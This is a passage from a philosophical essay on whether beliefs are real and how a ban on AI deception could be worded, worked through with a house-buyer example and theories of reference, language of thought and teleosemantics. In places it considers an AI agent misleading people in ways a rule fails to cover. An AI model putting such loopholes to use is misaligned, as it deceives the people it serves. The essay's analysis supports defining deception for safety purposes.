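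On Lewis's method, a ban on deception could be vacuous even if people had beliefs. None of the four platitudes is about truth or falsity, so a brain state might satisfy all of them, and count as a belief, without being the sort of thing that can be false. Lewis allows that some platitudes may be so important that nothing can violate them and still count as a belief. Anyone who wants to keep the ban from being vacuous has reason to include "beliefs are true or false" among these, but that makes it harder for anything to qualify as a belief.

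Lewis also holds that either all the words for mental states refer to something or none do. If "belief" refers to nothing because folk psychology has failed, then so does "intention", and a rule against intentionally causing false beliefs forbids nothing, both because there are no beliefs to cause and because nobody has intentions.

### Words that outlive a theory

On Lewis's account, a word refers to whatever fits a description. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a rival account, on which the description matters much less. Someone introduces a word for a particular thing, other people pick it up from them, and the word keeps referring to that thing for as long as the chain of speakers lasts. Suppose the story of Jonah grew out of tall tales about a man who never met a large fish, while an unrelated man did survive three days inside one. Most philosophers think "Jonah" would refer to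 the man the tales were about, although the other man fits the story better.

William Lycan applies this causal-historical account to belief. He thinks the word "points dimly" towards some kind of information-carrying inner state, which psychologists do not yet understand and which may have few of the properties that people now ascribe to beliefs. Lycan can therefore accept much of what Churchland says about folk psychology and still hold that there are beliefs.

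On Lycan's view, the ban is still about something, but nobody yet knows exactly what it forbids. That may not matter much in ordinary cases. People had workable rules about water long before they knew its chemical composition, because they could point to samples of it, and the buyer in the garage case is a very clear example of a deceived person. It would matter more in cases unlike the clear examples, such as a message that changes what a person does without changing anything they would say.

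Lycan's account also seems to make it too easy for a word to refer. Ramsey, Stich and Garon objected that it would let chemists say that phlogiston existed after all, that it was oxygen, and that earlier chemists were wrong about a lot of things. A theory on which almost no word loses its referent gives little reassurance that "belief" has one.

### Can a theory of reference settle the matter?

Stich, one of the three philosophers who made that objection, withdrew it when he changed his mind about eliminativism. He developed his reasons in his 1996 book *Deconstructing the Mind*. *Do True Believers Exist?* contains an early version of them, and begins with the gap between the errors of folk psychology and the conclusion that there are no beliefs. Eliminativists usually fill the gap by assuming that a word refers only to things that fit nearly all of the description associated with it. A strict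 version of that assumption proves too much, because every current theory probably contains some errors, and so almost nothing we now believe in would exist.

Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions about what words refer to. Stich suggests an experiment in which readers pick a theory they accept and a word central to it, imagine discovering that one claim after another in the theory is false, and ask at each step whether the word still refers to anything. He reports that after enough steps most people no longer have a clear opinion. If people have no clear intuition at that point, and a theory of reference only describes our intuitions, then the question has no answer. So if eliminativists are right about how bad folk psychology is, "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false. Stich concedes that he has little data to support this.

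He also asks why anyone should care about reference. Reference, as people intuitively understand it, is one of many slightly different ways of matching words with things. He calls one of the others REFERENCE*. Even if "believes" refers to nobody, it may well REFER* to a great many people, and only intuition favours reference over REFERENCE*. This helps someone drafting a rule, who can stipulate which states the word "belief" covers. The stipulation works whether or not the word meant those states all along.

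Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, find a further gap. Even if an eliminativist has shown that the word "belief" refers to nothing, concluding that there are no beliefs requires the principle that something is a belief if and only if "is a belief" refers to it. Bishop and Stich accept that real reference must satisfy this principle, but nobody has shown that the relations philosophers have proposed, such as fitting a description or standing at the end of a causal chain, do so. The objection applies equally to Lycan's argument for beliefs. According to Jackson (2009), in *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference*, Stich avoids the problem by refusing to let the debate depend on reference.

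Mallon, Machery and colleagues (2009), in *Against Arguments from Reference*, reach a similar conclusion from an experiment they had run earlier. They told students in the United States and Hong Kong about John, who has heard only one thing about Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In the story, a man called Schmidt did the work and Gödel took the credit. They then asked the students whom John is talking about when he says "Gödel". Most of the American students chose the man who took the credit, as a causal-historical theory predicts. Most of the Hong Kong students chose Schmidt, who fits the description. Large minorities in both groups gave the other answer, as high as 45 per cent of the Americans in one case.

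Perhaps, then, words refer differently for people with different intuitions. Mallon and colleagues apply this idea to "belief". If folk psychology is badly wrong, a person whose intuitions follow descriptions could truly say "beliefs do not exist", while a person whose intuitions follow causal chains could truly say "beliefs do exist". They would not contradict each other, just as a New Yorker who says "it's noon" does not contradict a Parisian who says "it's not noon". A ban on deception would forbid nothing if the first person wrote it, but would be binding if the second did. Few people could tell which sort of ban they had written, because hardly anyone knows which intuitions they would have in all the relevant cases. Mallon and colleagues find such results absurd, and they advise philosophers to stop drawing conclusions about what exists from theories of reference.

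Their evidence is open to question. *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma* (Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson, 2010) argues that the Gödel experiments do not bear on which theory of reference is correct. Machery, Mallon and colleagues reply that most of these criticisms miss what they were arguing. In any case, the students answered a question about a person's name, and extending the result to a word like "belief" requires a further assumption. The gap that Bishop and Stich found does not depend on the experiments.

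### Quine on eliminating and explaining

W. V. Quine doubted that eliminating mental states differs much from identifying them with states of the body. In *Word and Object* (1960) he first sounds like an eliminativist: "The bodily states exist anyway; why add the others?" But he then asks whether this view gets rid of mental states or gives a theory of them, and answers that the distinction is "unreal".

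His model for this comes from mathematics, as *Quine on Explication and Elimination* (2020) explains. Mathematicians need ordered pairs, in which (*a*, *b*) differs from (*b*, *a*) unless *a* and *b* are the same. Philosophers puzzled over what an ordered pair is. Norbert Wiener and Kazimierz Kuratowski each proposed using a certain set instead. Kuratowski's set is {{*a*}, {*a*, *b*}}, which differs from {{*b*}, {*a*, *b*}} whenever *a* and *b* differ, so it does everything that mathematicians want from a pair. No theorem depends on whether one says that ordered pairs have turned out to be sets or that there are no ordered pairs and sets replace them.

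Suppose neuroscientists find a state that plays the role of the buyer's belief that there is a garage. On Quine's view, it makes no practical difference whether they call this state the belief or say that it replaces the belief. Either way, an engineer can describe the state in the ban.

This helps only if such a state exists. Mathematicians could state in one line what they wanted from an ordered pair, and they found several sets that met the requirement. The list of what people want from a belief is far longer, and perhaps nothing meets all of it. Nobody says demons turned out to be neurological conditions, because those conditions do so little of what people thought demons did.

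### A ban inside a fiction

An eliminativist who accepts that nothing plays the role of belief may still be unable to stop talking about beliefs. Mental fictionalists propose treating this talk as a kind of storytelling. Parent (2024), in *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, compares it to talk about Santa Claus. "Santa Claus wears a red suit" is true if it is short for "according to common folklore, Santa Claus wears a red suit". Similarly, "some actions are caused by beliefs" can be short for "according to the folk theory of psychology, some actions are caused by beliefs", which an eliminativist can accept.

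There is no folklore about the mind of any particular house buyer. Parent answers that the fiction can contain general principles, such as that the winner of a contest normally believes that they won. Together with facts that are not about the mind, these principles imply claims about individuals. He suggests writing the fiction out as an explicit set of sentences, *F*, from which a computer program could derive the consequences. The ban would then read:

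Never perform an action if *F*, together with the other facts, implies that it causes someone to have a false belief.

In the garage case, *F* might contain the principle that when people have always found two things together and learn that one is present, they come to believe that the other is too. The facts are that wide driveways in the buyer's part of town always lead to garages, that the agent mentioned a wide driveway, and that the house has no garage. Together, the principle and these facts imply that the remark caused a false belief. They don't imply that the message "there is no garage" would cause one. So the ban forbids the driveway remark and permits the other message, even though beliefs exist only in the story.

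A rule can bind people even if it relies on a fiction. Many regard the legal personhood of companies as a fiction, yet companies pay their fines in real money. In the garage case, a real buyer signs a contract for a house without the parking they asked about, so the rule prevents more than a harm within a story, which one might think is not worth preventing.

Parent's version reads talk of beliefs as fiction only where people cannot manage without it, as when someone explains that Dad wants margarine because he believes it is healthier. Elsewhere the words keep their ordinary meaning, and an eliminativist will say that "beliefs exist" is false. An agent that predicts people from the states of their brains never needs to talk of beliefs. If the agent's needs determined how to read the ban, the ban would have its ordinary meaning and would again forbid nothing. To support a ban, Parent's version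 would have to be changed so that the reading depends on the needs of the people who wrote the rule.

They would also have to control what goes into *F*. Parent lets the fictionalist add or remove sentences at will, which is harmless when the aim is only to make sense of everyday talk. In a rule, though, changing *F* changes what is forbidden. If the rule's writers left out the principle about things that always go together, the rule would permit the remark about the driveway. And however carefully they wrote *F*, an agent with a detailed model of the buyer's brain might find a message that misled the buyer in a way no principle in *F* covered.

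## Do psychology and neuroscience support beliefs as real inner states?

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that beliefs are real inner states, expected science to confirm folk psychology rather than replace it. Psychologists have since found much evidence for the kind of inner structure he described. But most of it comes from studies of vision, infants, animals and snap judgements, and only a little concerns beliefs like the house buyer's.

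### Sentences in the head

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that people think in an inner system of symbols. The system has a grammar for combining simple symbols into sentences, but it isn't English or any other spoken language. To believe that a house has a garage, on this view, is to have a mental sentence with that meaning that plays the role of a belief in guiding reasoning and action. To want the house to have a garage is to have the same sentence play the role of a desire.

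Philosophers often picture this as a "belief box" and a "desire box", and write mental sentences in capitals. The boxes stand for causal roles, not places in the brain. When the buyer reads the agent's remark, THE DRIVEWAY IS WIDE enters the belief box, which already contains IF THE DRIVEWAY IS WIDE, THE HOUSE HAS A GARAGE. A mechanical process that responds only to the shapes of symbols, as a computer does, can then add THE HOUSE HAS A GARAGE. Fodor thought this explained how a physical object can reason, though it leaves open how the symbols get their meanings.

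Fodor's view requires more than the functionalism that Churchland compared to alchemy, because the state that plays the role of a belief must also have parts arranged like those of a sentence.

### Prediction and systematic thought

Realists often begin by arguing that folk psychology would not predict behavior so well unless the states it describes existed. Dewhurst (2017), in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, imagines a colleague who stands up and walks to the office fridge. Anyone familiar with how people use fridges can predict that she will take something out. Someone who also knows that she is hungry and that she believes there is chocolate in the fridge can predict what she will take.

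Like Lewis's similar argument, this is better evidence that the colleague has some state that carries information about the chocolate than that the state is a sentence. Dewhurst points out that people's everyday ideas about physics also give good predictions, despite some false assumptions about how objects move.

Fodor's other main argument starts from the observation that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In general, anyone who can think that *a* stands in some relation to *b* can also think that *b* stands in that relation to *a*. This would be a strange coincidence if thoughts had no parts, but it is what one would expect if they consist of reusable symbols.

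*Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) suggests a way to resist this argument, by distinguishing patterns in people's thinking from structure in what they think. The proposition that John loves Mary might have parts even if the brain state that represents it does not. Representations other than sentences can also have reusable parts. For example, a map that can show a church north of a school can also show the school north of the church.

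### Six marks of a language of thought

In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) therefore rely very little on this argument. They list six properties expected of a language of thought and look for them in parts of the mind that seem least like language.

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | One part can go while the others stay. "Square" can be deleted from "pink square", but in a picture the same patch shows both the colour and the shape |
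| Role-filler independence | Roles and the things that fill them keep their identity. John is the same John whether he loves or is loved |
| Predicate–argument structure | One part describes what another part picks out, so the whole can be true or false |
| Logical operators | There are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if" |
| Inferential promiscuity | The representation is available for many inferences, automatically and without the help of spoken language |
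| Abstract content | A symbol can mean "bottle" without specifying a shape or colour |

A system need not have all six properties. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict that the properties will tend to occur together, which would be surprising if there were no language of thought. Predicate–argument structure matters most for a ban on deception, because it gives a representation the form of something that can be false. It is less clear that pictures and maps can be false, though they can be inaccurate.

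### Cups, parrots and Ibbonif

Some of the evidence concerns whether animals and young children reason with "or" and "not". In one test, an experimenter hides a treat in one of two cups, A or B, and then shows that A is empty. Many animals, and children as young as two, choose B. They might be reasoning "it is in A or B; it is not in A; so it is in B". But Mody and Carey pointed out in 2016 that they might only be thinking "maybe A" and "maybe B", and dropping the first thought when they see that A is empty.

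Mody and Carey therefore used four cups, hid one treat in the first pair and another in the second, and then showed that one cup was empty. An animal or child that treats each cup only as a separate possibility has three cups left and no reason to prefer any of them, so it should choose the empty cup's partner a third of the time. One that can reason with "or" knows that the partner must hold a treat. Children of two and a half failed, while three-year-olds and five-year-olds passed. Griffin, an African grey parrot, chose correctly on nearly every trial of a modified version and did better than the five-year-olds.

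Susan Carey herself doubts that this shows a symbol for "or" in minds without language. She thinks baboons and young children imagine one possibility at a time, which would explain why they often choose a guaranteed treat only about half the time in such tasks. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues instead attribute this to the tasks' demands on memory. They cite an easier task in which children chose between two transparent gumball machines, one that might deliver the gumball they wanted and one that was certain to. Three-year-olds chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Griffin's score is also hard to explain on Carey's view.

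Another experiment, by Kurdi and Dunham, is closer to ordinary belief. They studied implicit attitudes, the quick likes and dislikes that psychologists measure by how fast people sort words into categories. Many psychologists had thought these were mere associations, which build up when two things repeatedly occur together. Participants read, for example, that a green circle would mean an invented person called Ibbonif was trustworthy, while a purple pentagon would mean he was malicious. They then saw one of the shapes.

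People's attitude toward Ibbonif depended on the shape they saw. Those who saw the pentagon came to dislike Ibbonif, as the sentence implied. If people only formed associations, their attitude should have been neutral whatever the shape, because Ibbonif's name appeared with one good word and one bad word. Those who read a conditional sentence but saw no shape formed no attitude either way.

Kurdi and Dunham also tested a fallacy. Participants read that a green circle would mean Ibbonif was malicious, and then saw a different shape, such as an orange square, which implied nothing about him. Only those who had made the corresponding mistake on a separate logic question came to dislike Ibbonif, so even the errors followed the form of an inference.

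In related work by Kurdi and Banaji, telling people once that they would see a group paired with pleasant or unpleasant pictures changed their attitudes more than 37 actual pairings did. Showing them the pairings as well had no detectable further effect. This fits the garage case, in which the buyer reads a single remark and draws a conclusion from it. We would also expect this result if people store the information in a form they can reason with.

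### Objections to the evidence

In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan (2023) replies that people find logical reasoning much harder than they should if the mind ran on logical symbols. Children under about five struggle to learn categories defined by even the simplest logical rules, and adults notoriously struggle with "one or the other but not both". In one nonverbal experiment, participants had to sort scenes by who was acting and who was acted upon. About 40 per cent did not discover the rule in the time allowed. Those who did were better at recognising typical agents than untypical ones, although role-filler independence suggests that it should not matter who fills the role.

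Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer that people's mistakes come mostly from how the mind stores and updates beliefs rather than from their form. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because they count good reasoning as evidence for it but don't count bad reasoning as evidence against it. The experiment on agents counts against the hypothesis less than it seems to, because people can use a distinction all the time without realising that an experimenter wants them to sort pictures by it.

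Other critics, including Attah and Machery, think the six properties are too easy to find. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply with an example from visual memory. When people remember several objects, they can forget whether a book was open or closed while remembering its colour, or attribute one object's feature to another. This suggests that memory uses separate symbols for separate features. Psychologists once thought that memory stored an object's features as a single bundle. If they had been right, people would have tended to forget the features together, and that would have counted against the hypothesis.

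Griffiths, Kumar and McCoy object to a different part of the case, the evidence from computer models. Models that combine logical symbols with probabilities match the way people learn some new concepts. But neural networks can be made to learn in much the same way without explicit symbols, so a good match does not show that the brain contains symbols. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agree, and say their case rests on the experiments. *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023) goes further, treating the hypothesis as a source of models that are "always wrong, sometimes useful", because the underlying processes never quite meet its requirements.

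The evidence counts against Churchland's claim that the concepts of folk psychology have stagnated, since psychologists are using very similar concepts to make new discoveries. It doesn't settle whether memory works like the small network that Ramsey and colleagues trained, because a network might store everything in shared weights and still behave as a system of symbols, as Quilty-Dunn and colleagues acknowledge.

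### Has neuroscience replaced belief with prediction?

Churchland expected neuroscientists to develop their own account of people, one that doesn't refer to beliefs. The best-known candidate is predictive processing, which the philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy have developed from work by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. On this account, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses. Higher levels predict the activity of lower ones, which send back the errors, and the brain revises its model to reduce them.

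How far it revises depends on *precision*, which is roughly how reliable the brain takes a signal or prediction to be. In the simplest case,

new estimate = old estimate + *w* × (input − old estimate), where *w* = *π*ᵢ/(*π*ᵢ + *π*ₚ).

Here *π*ᵢ is the precision of the input and *π*ₚ that of the prediction. If *π*ᵢ is 9 and *π*ₚ is 1, *w* is 0.9, and the estimate moves nine-tenths of the way to the input. If the values are swapped, it moves only a tenth of the way.

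The brain can also reduce an error by changing the world, which is called *active inference*. Someone reaching for a mug strongly predicts that their hand is on it, and their muscles move until the prediction comes true. These models can also treat goals as predictions. According to *Hierarchical Active Inference* (2018), the value of an outcome corresponds to the logarithm of its prior probability, the probability the model gives it in advance. If the buyer's model gives covered parking a prior probability of 0.8 and street parking 0.2, covered parking is worth about 1.4 units more than street parking (ln 0.8 − ln 0.2).

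Dewhurst thinks these predictions differ from beliefs as Fodor and Churchland both understood them. People ordinarily say that someone either believes there is a garage or doesn't, while a predictive model might raise the probability of a garage from 0.5 to 0.95. Many of the predictions concern edges and patches of light, which nobody has everyday beliefs about. A single prediction can also both describe the world and drive action, so it seems to be a belief and a desire at once.

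He doesn't conclude that people should stop talking about beliefs. He thinks such talk describes broad patterns in behaviour, and that it was a mistake to look for beliefs inside the head. But Hohwy's work suggests that realists need not give up yet. When someone sees parts of a cat pass behind a fence, their brain can do better by predicting a whole cat that persists while the visible parts change. Predictions at that level are about cats, and presumably garages, even if they are probabilistic.

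The sharper dispute is over desire. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that one prediction cannot be both a belief and a desire at the same time. To move a hand to a mug, the brain must give high precision to the prediction that the hand is already there, which makes *w* small and leaves the prediction almost unaffected by sensory input. Yet people track where their hand is while they reach, and correct the movement if something disturbs it. They seem to need separate states for where the hand is and where they want it to be.

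Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, argue that the apparent conflict between the two comes from confusing two kinds of model. Models of how muscles move need no desires, and nothing in folk psychology implies that they do. Models of decisions contain terms that represent what an agent wants and how strongly it wants it, although these terms are not labelled as desires. Smith and colleagues simulated an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons, and they could distinguish a drive to gain information from a drive to gain reward. Others would still merge belief and desire. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that the dichotomy is unnecessary.

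Whoever is right, this dispute threatens desire more than belief. Even the theorists who would do without desires keep states that represent how the world probably is. A ban on deception needs the target to have such states, and it can be reworded to cover probabilities, for example by forbidding the agent to make the buyer much more confident that there is a garage when there isn't. Merging belief with desire would be a bigger problem for the requirement that the deceiver act intentionally.

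Predictive processing is not strong evidence for realism either. Yon and colleagues note that its mathematics can describe any plausible biological system, including a bacterium or a birch tree, as though it had a predictive model of its surroundings. Fitting that description therefore cannot by itself show that a house buyer has beliefs.

### The realist's ban

A realist like Fodor can simply say that the ban in the garage case forbids causing the buyer to have an inner state that represents the house as having a garage and plays the role of a belief. On this view, the eliminativist's objection fails because that state exists and the remark about the driveway causes it.

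The engineer must find the whole sentence in the buyer's brain, including any "not", and check that it is guiding the buyer's plans as a belief would. The honest message "there is no garage" also makes the buyer think of garages, and on Fodor's view it puts NOT: THE HOUSE HAS A GARAGE into the belief box. An engineer who looked only for brain activity connected with garages would therefore forbid the honest message along with the deceptive one. The buyer may also imagine a garage, or hope for one, without being deceived. No experiment described here comes close to reading such a sentence from a brain.

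Some findings would suggest that there is no such state. If a single stored belief caused the buyer to ask for the garage key, measure up for shelves and tell friends about the garage, then all three should normally stop together once someone tells the buyer the truth. If people regularly had to unlearn each behaviour separately, that would be evidence against a single belief. One or two lapses would not, since people forget things and act from habit.

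Neuroscientists could look for the same thing more directly. If no intervention could remove the information about the garage without disturbing unrelated memories, such as the price or the colour of the door, that would support the picture of memory that Ramsey and colleagues drew from their network. The evidence would be stronger if researchers also searched hard for a hidden code in which the brain stores propositions separately, and found none.

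Such results would refute Fodor's account of belief. They would refute realism about belief altogether only if the brain also lacked any state, less like a sentence, that carried the information about the garage and guided the buyer's actions.

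## What could make a state of the brain false?

Suppose neuroscientists find a state, *G*, in the house buyer's brain that appears when the buyer reads the remark about the driveway and later causes the buyer to look for a garage key. A complete physical description of *G* would list which neurons fire, how fast, and what happens as a result. None of these physical events or properties can be false, just as a kidney can't be false. *G* can be false only if it means something, such as that the house has a garage. Fodor's account of mental sentences left open where such meanings come from.

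### The disjunction problem

The simplest idea is that a state means whatever causes it, as smoke means fire. Philosophers call this the crude causal theory, and a frog shows what is wrong with it. Frogs shoot out their tongues at anything small, dark and moving. A passing fly puts the frog's visual system into a state, *R*, which triggers the tongue. If an experimenter rolls a pellet past, the frog enters *R* again, snaps, and swallows the pellet. It seems to have made a mistake, but the crude causal theory implies that it hasn't:

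1. *R* means whatever causes it.
2. Flies cause *R*, and so do pellets.
3. So *R* means "there is a fly or a pellet".
4. There was a pellet, so *R* was true.

Anything that fools the frog becomes part of what *R* means, so the frog can never be wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory gives states "or" meanings that they shouldn't have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The theory implies that this person is right too, because they are thinking that there is a cat or some crumpled paper.

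In the garage case, both real garages and remarks about wide driveways cause *G*. If the crude causal theory were right, *G* would therefore mean "there is a garage, or somebody has mentioned a wide driveway". That is true, and by the same reasoning nobody could ever deceive anybody.

A state's most common cause need not be what it means. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, discusses vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. He supposes that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the "eagle" calls, since a needless glance upwards does little harm and a missed eagle can be fatal. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up helps the monkeys only when an eagle is there.

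### Functions and failure

Papineau's answer belongs to *teleosemantics*, a family of theories on which the meaning of a state depends on its function. Animals have hearts today because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's function and making a thumping noise is not. A thing can have a function it doesn't perform. A diseased pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, and sperm have the function of fertilising an egg, though nearly all die without doing so.

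Functions therefore give a standard that a physical thing can fail to meet. The standard comes from the thing's history, usually from natural selection, although many of these philosophers also count learning. Saying that something has failed at its function describes it without implying that anyone should have acted differently.

Teleosemantics could help both sides of the dispute about belief. Realists can use it to explain how beliefs can be false, and eliminativists can accept that brain states have functions without accepting that any of them are beliefs. Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* similarly uses functions to allow for false belief-like states in AI systems.

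### Four theories of the frog

Fred Dretske began with the idea of indication. A state *R* indicates a condition *C* if *C* holds and, given normal background conditions,

P(*C* | *R*) = 1.

A state can indicate only what is actually so, which is why indication alone can't explain how a state could be false. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A state gets this function through evolution or learning, and it can fail to perform it.

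He then raised a difficulty for his own proposal. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment, away from oxygen, which is harmful to them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. This looks like a natural case of error, but it is one only if the internal magnets have the function of indicating low oxygen. If their function is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north, they have worked perfectly.

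Dretske's solution was to require learning. If an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, no fixed list of signals will cover everything its state responds to, so the state must represent the thing itself. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is eventually complete. The requirement also seems to imply that inborn perception can never be mistaken. Dretske later appears to have dropped learning as a general condition.

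Ruth Millikan looks instead at how an organism uses the state. She distinguishes the *producer* of a representation from its *consumer*. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, it is the producer, and the beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. Inside a frog, the visual system produces *R* and the system that controls the tongue consumes it. For Millikan, *R* means whatever must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that made its ancestors successful. Snapping helped ancestral frogs only when it brought in food, so *R* means "there is frog food here now". *R* is therefore false when the pellet triggers it.

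Papineau gives a similar formula. If a consumer whose purpose is to achieve an end *E* responds to *R* with behaviour *B*, then *R* represents the condition that ensures *B* achieves *E*. For human beings, he starts with desires. A desire for food has the function of getting food. If it combines with a belief to send someone to the fridge, that belief means that there is food in the fridge, because food being there would make the trip succeed.

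In Karen Neander's theory of perception, a sensory state represents the input that natural selection favoured the system for responding to. A frog's eyes and brain respond to small, dark, moving things but not to nutrition, so selection cannot have favoured them for detecting nutrition. *R* therefore means "there is something small, dark and moving here", and the frog is right about the pellet. It can still make mistakes. A frog with a certain kind of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even its own legs.

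| Theory | What determines the meaning | Is the frog wrong about the pellet? | Is the bacterium wrong about the bar magnet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske, before he required learning | What the state has the function of indicating | Unclear | Unclear |
| Millikan | What its users need in order to succeed in the normal way | Yes | Yes |
| Papineau | What ensures that the resulting behaviour achieves its end | Yes, if the end is food | Yes, if the end is to avoid oxygen |
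| Neander | What the sensory system was selected to respond to | No | Presumably not |

The disagreement matters for deception. Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill each morning to see it. The liking for red spreads only because it happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Someone could lure the kimu to their deaths by planting a red flag among the snorf. For Millikan, the state that attracts them means something like "fewer snorf this way", so the flag gives them a false representation. Neander holds that the state means "red", so the kimu have not misrepresented anything.

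Pietroski thinks it absurd to credit the kimu with thoughts about snorf, which they may never have seen and couldn't recognise. He seems right about what the kimu would notice, but a rule that protected them only from mistakes about colour would give them little protection.

### The firefly's signal

Female *Photuris* fireflies copy the mating flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the *Photinus* males that respond. On Millikan's theory, the male has a false representation, because the system that steers him towards the flash does its job in the normal way only if a *Photinus* female is there. But the *Photuris* female presumably has no intentions, so the traditional definition of deception does not apply to her.

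Biologists usually replace the intention with a pattern of benefit and harm: the sender of a misleading signal gains and the receiver loses. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue that this is also wrong, because people tell white lies. Erat and Gneezy found that some people will even tell a lie that costs them a little and helps someone else a lot. Artiga and Paternotte found no real examples of such generous deception in other animals, but they think a definition should not rule it out. They propose that something is deceptive if and only if

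1. it has the function of misinforming another organism, or of keeping it from acquiring some piece of information; and
2. it succeeds.

The first condition separates deception from error. Low-ranking capuchin monkeys sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys and leaves more food for the callers. A capuchin that mistakes something for a predator and gives the call also misinforms the others, but misinforming them is not what the call is for. The definition also covers deception without signals, such as camouflage, or passion flowers that imitate butterfly eggs and so deter butterflies whose larvae would eat the plants.

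Artiga and Paternotte allow that human behaviour can get its function from the person's intention. When Bill Clinton denied having had sexual relations with "that woman", his denial had the function of producing a false belief because he meant it to. Appealing to intention brings folk psychology back into the account of the deceiver. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) avoids this by holding that human behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, even if the person did not intend to deceive anyone.

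The function of the remark about the driveway is less obvious. The agent chose it to get a signature, but a biological example suggests that misleading the buyer was also one of its functions. Neander imagines antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin that increases their oxygen uptake. This lets them reach higher ground, where they find richer pasture and become healthier. Natural selection favours the alteration because of this whole chain of effects. Similarly, the remark made a signature more likely by misleading the buyer, so its misleading effect was part of the reason the agent chose it. If the agent had instead praised the view, and the buyer had signed because of the view but somehow also come to believe there was a garage, the agent would have misinformed the buyer without deceiving them.

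### A ban without the word "belief"

Teleosemantics suggests a new version of the ban:

Do not cause states in people that fail by the standard of their own function.

A ban on causing any state that fails in this way is too broad, because a bad oyster also causes such a state. The ban should cover only representations, meaning states whose function is to guide behaviour in a way that suits some condition. A representation fails, in the relevant sense, when that condition does not hold.

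In the garage case, *G* and the buyer's desire for covered parking together lead the buyer to sign. On Papineau's account, *G* means whatever would make signing satisfy that desire. A garage alone would not be enough, since the seller must also own the house and the car must fit through the door. Papineau handles this general problem by comparing the different sets of beliefs that include the same belief. *G* also leads the buyer to ask for a garage key and to measure for shelves. All these actions need a garage to succeed, but the size of the car makes no difference to the shelves. So *G* means that there is a garage, and *G* is false.

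The ban therefore forbids the remark about the driveway and also the outright lie, which would cause the same state. The honest message, "there is no garage", causes a different state, which leads the buyer to look elsewhere or offer less. That state suits a house without a garage, so the ban permits the message. An engineer can tell the two states apart by what they lead the buyer to do, without needing to find a symbol for "not" in the buyer's brain.

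The buyer's brain has not malfunctioned, because the buyer drew the conclusion that local experience supported. According to Sperber (2009), in *Culturally transmitted misbeliefs*, errors that people pick up from one another tend to come from the limitations of the mechanisms that produce them, not from malfunctions. A ban on causing brain malfunctions would therefore miss most deception.

For the same reason, a theory like Neander's would suit the ban badly if extended from perception to beliefs. The buyer has learned to enter *G* in response to wide driveways. If *G* meant whatever it had become a response to, it might mean only that there was a wide driveway, and in that case the remark would not have misled anyone.

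The new wording does not distinguish misleading people from tampering with them. Some parasites alter the nervous systems of small crustaceans called amphipods, making them swim at the surface, where predators can eat them more easily. Artiga and Paternotte acknowledge that a full theory of deception may have to exclude such cases, as Mahon excludes beliefs that someone causes by surgery or drugs. But this is a minor fault in a ban, because few people would want an AI agent to be free to mislead people or tamper with them.

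### Garage or carport?

Fodor objected that functions are too vague to give states definite meanings. Suppose flies are the only small, dark, moving things in the frog's pond. Then snapping at flies is exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, and we can describe the function either way.

The usual reply is that two properties can occur together even though only one of them helps an animal survive. A heart both pumps and thumps, for example, but only the pumping keeps the animal alive. This distinction helps with some cases but not with the frog, because its ancestors survived both by detecting small, dark, moving things and by eating nutritious ones. Millikan and Neander each have a principled way to choose which of these the frog's brain state represents, but they choose differently.

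Dennett thinks such indeterminacy is harmless. Bergman argues that in the frog's case it is mild, like ordinary vagueness, and that there are good reasons to think it doesn't extend to human beliefs. People use their beliefs in far more ways than frogs use *R*. Suppose the house has a carport, an open-sided shelter for a car. *G* is true if it means "there is covered parking" and false if it means "there is a garage". The buyer's signature fits either meaning, but asking for a garage key fits only the second. But if the buyer only signs, it may be indeterminate whether *G* is false, and then it may also be indeterminate whether the agent broke the ban.

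### Beliefs about things evolution never met

Natural selection could have shaped states that represent food, predators and mates, but it is much harder to see how it could have produced ones that represent garages, quarks or democracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most serious objection to teleosemantics, and adds that no other naturalistic theory has solved the problem yet.

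Part of the answer is that learning also creates functions. A buyer who has often used garages has learned to recognise and look for them, and the resulting states exist because they helped. Millikan adds that a mechanism can pass on its function to something new. An octopus can produce a pattern that no octopus has displayed before, and the pattern still has the function of matching the seabed, because the mechanism that produced it has that function. Similarly, an inborn ability to learn faces can produce a state whose function is to recognise one particular person.

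A third suggestion is that people build complicated concepts out of simpler ones. This would explain how people can think about unicorns, which have never caused anything or helped anyone, but nobody has shown in detail how it works for most concepts. The theory is therefore least developed for ideas like solvency or legal liability, where deception can do great harm.

### Swampman

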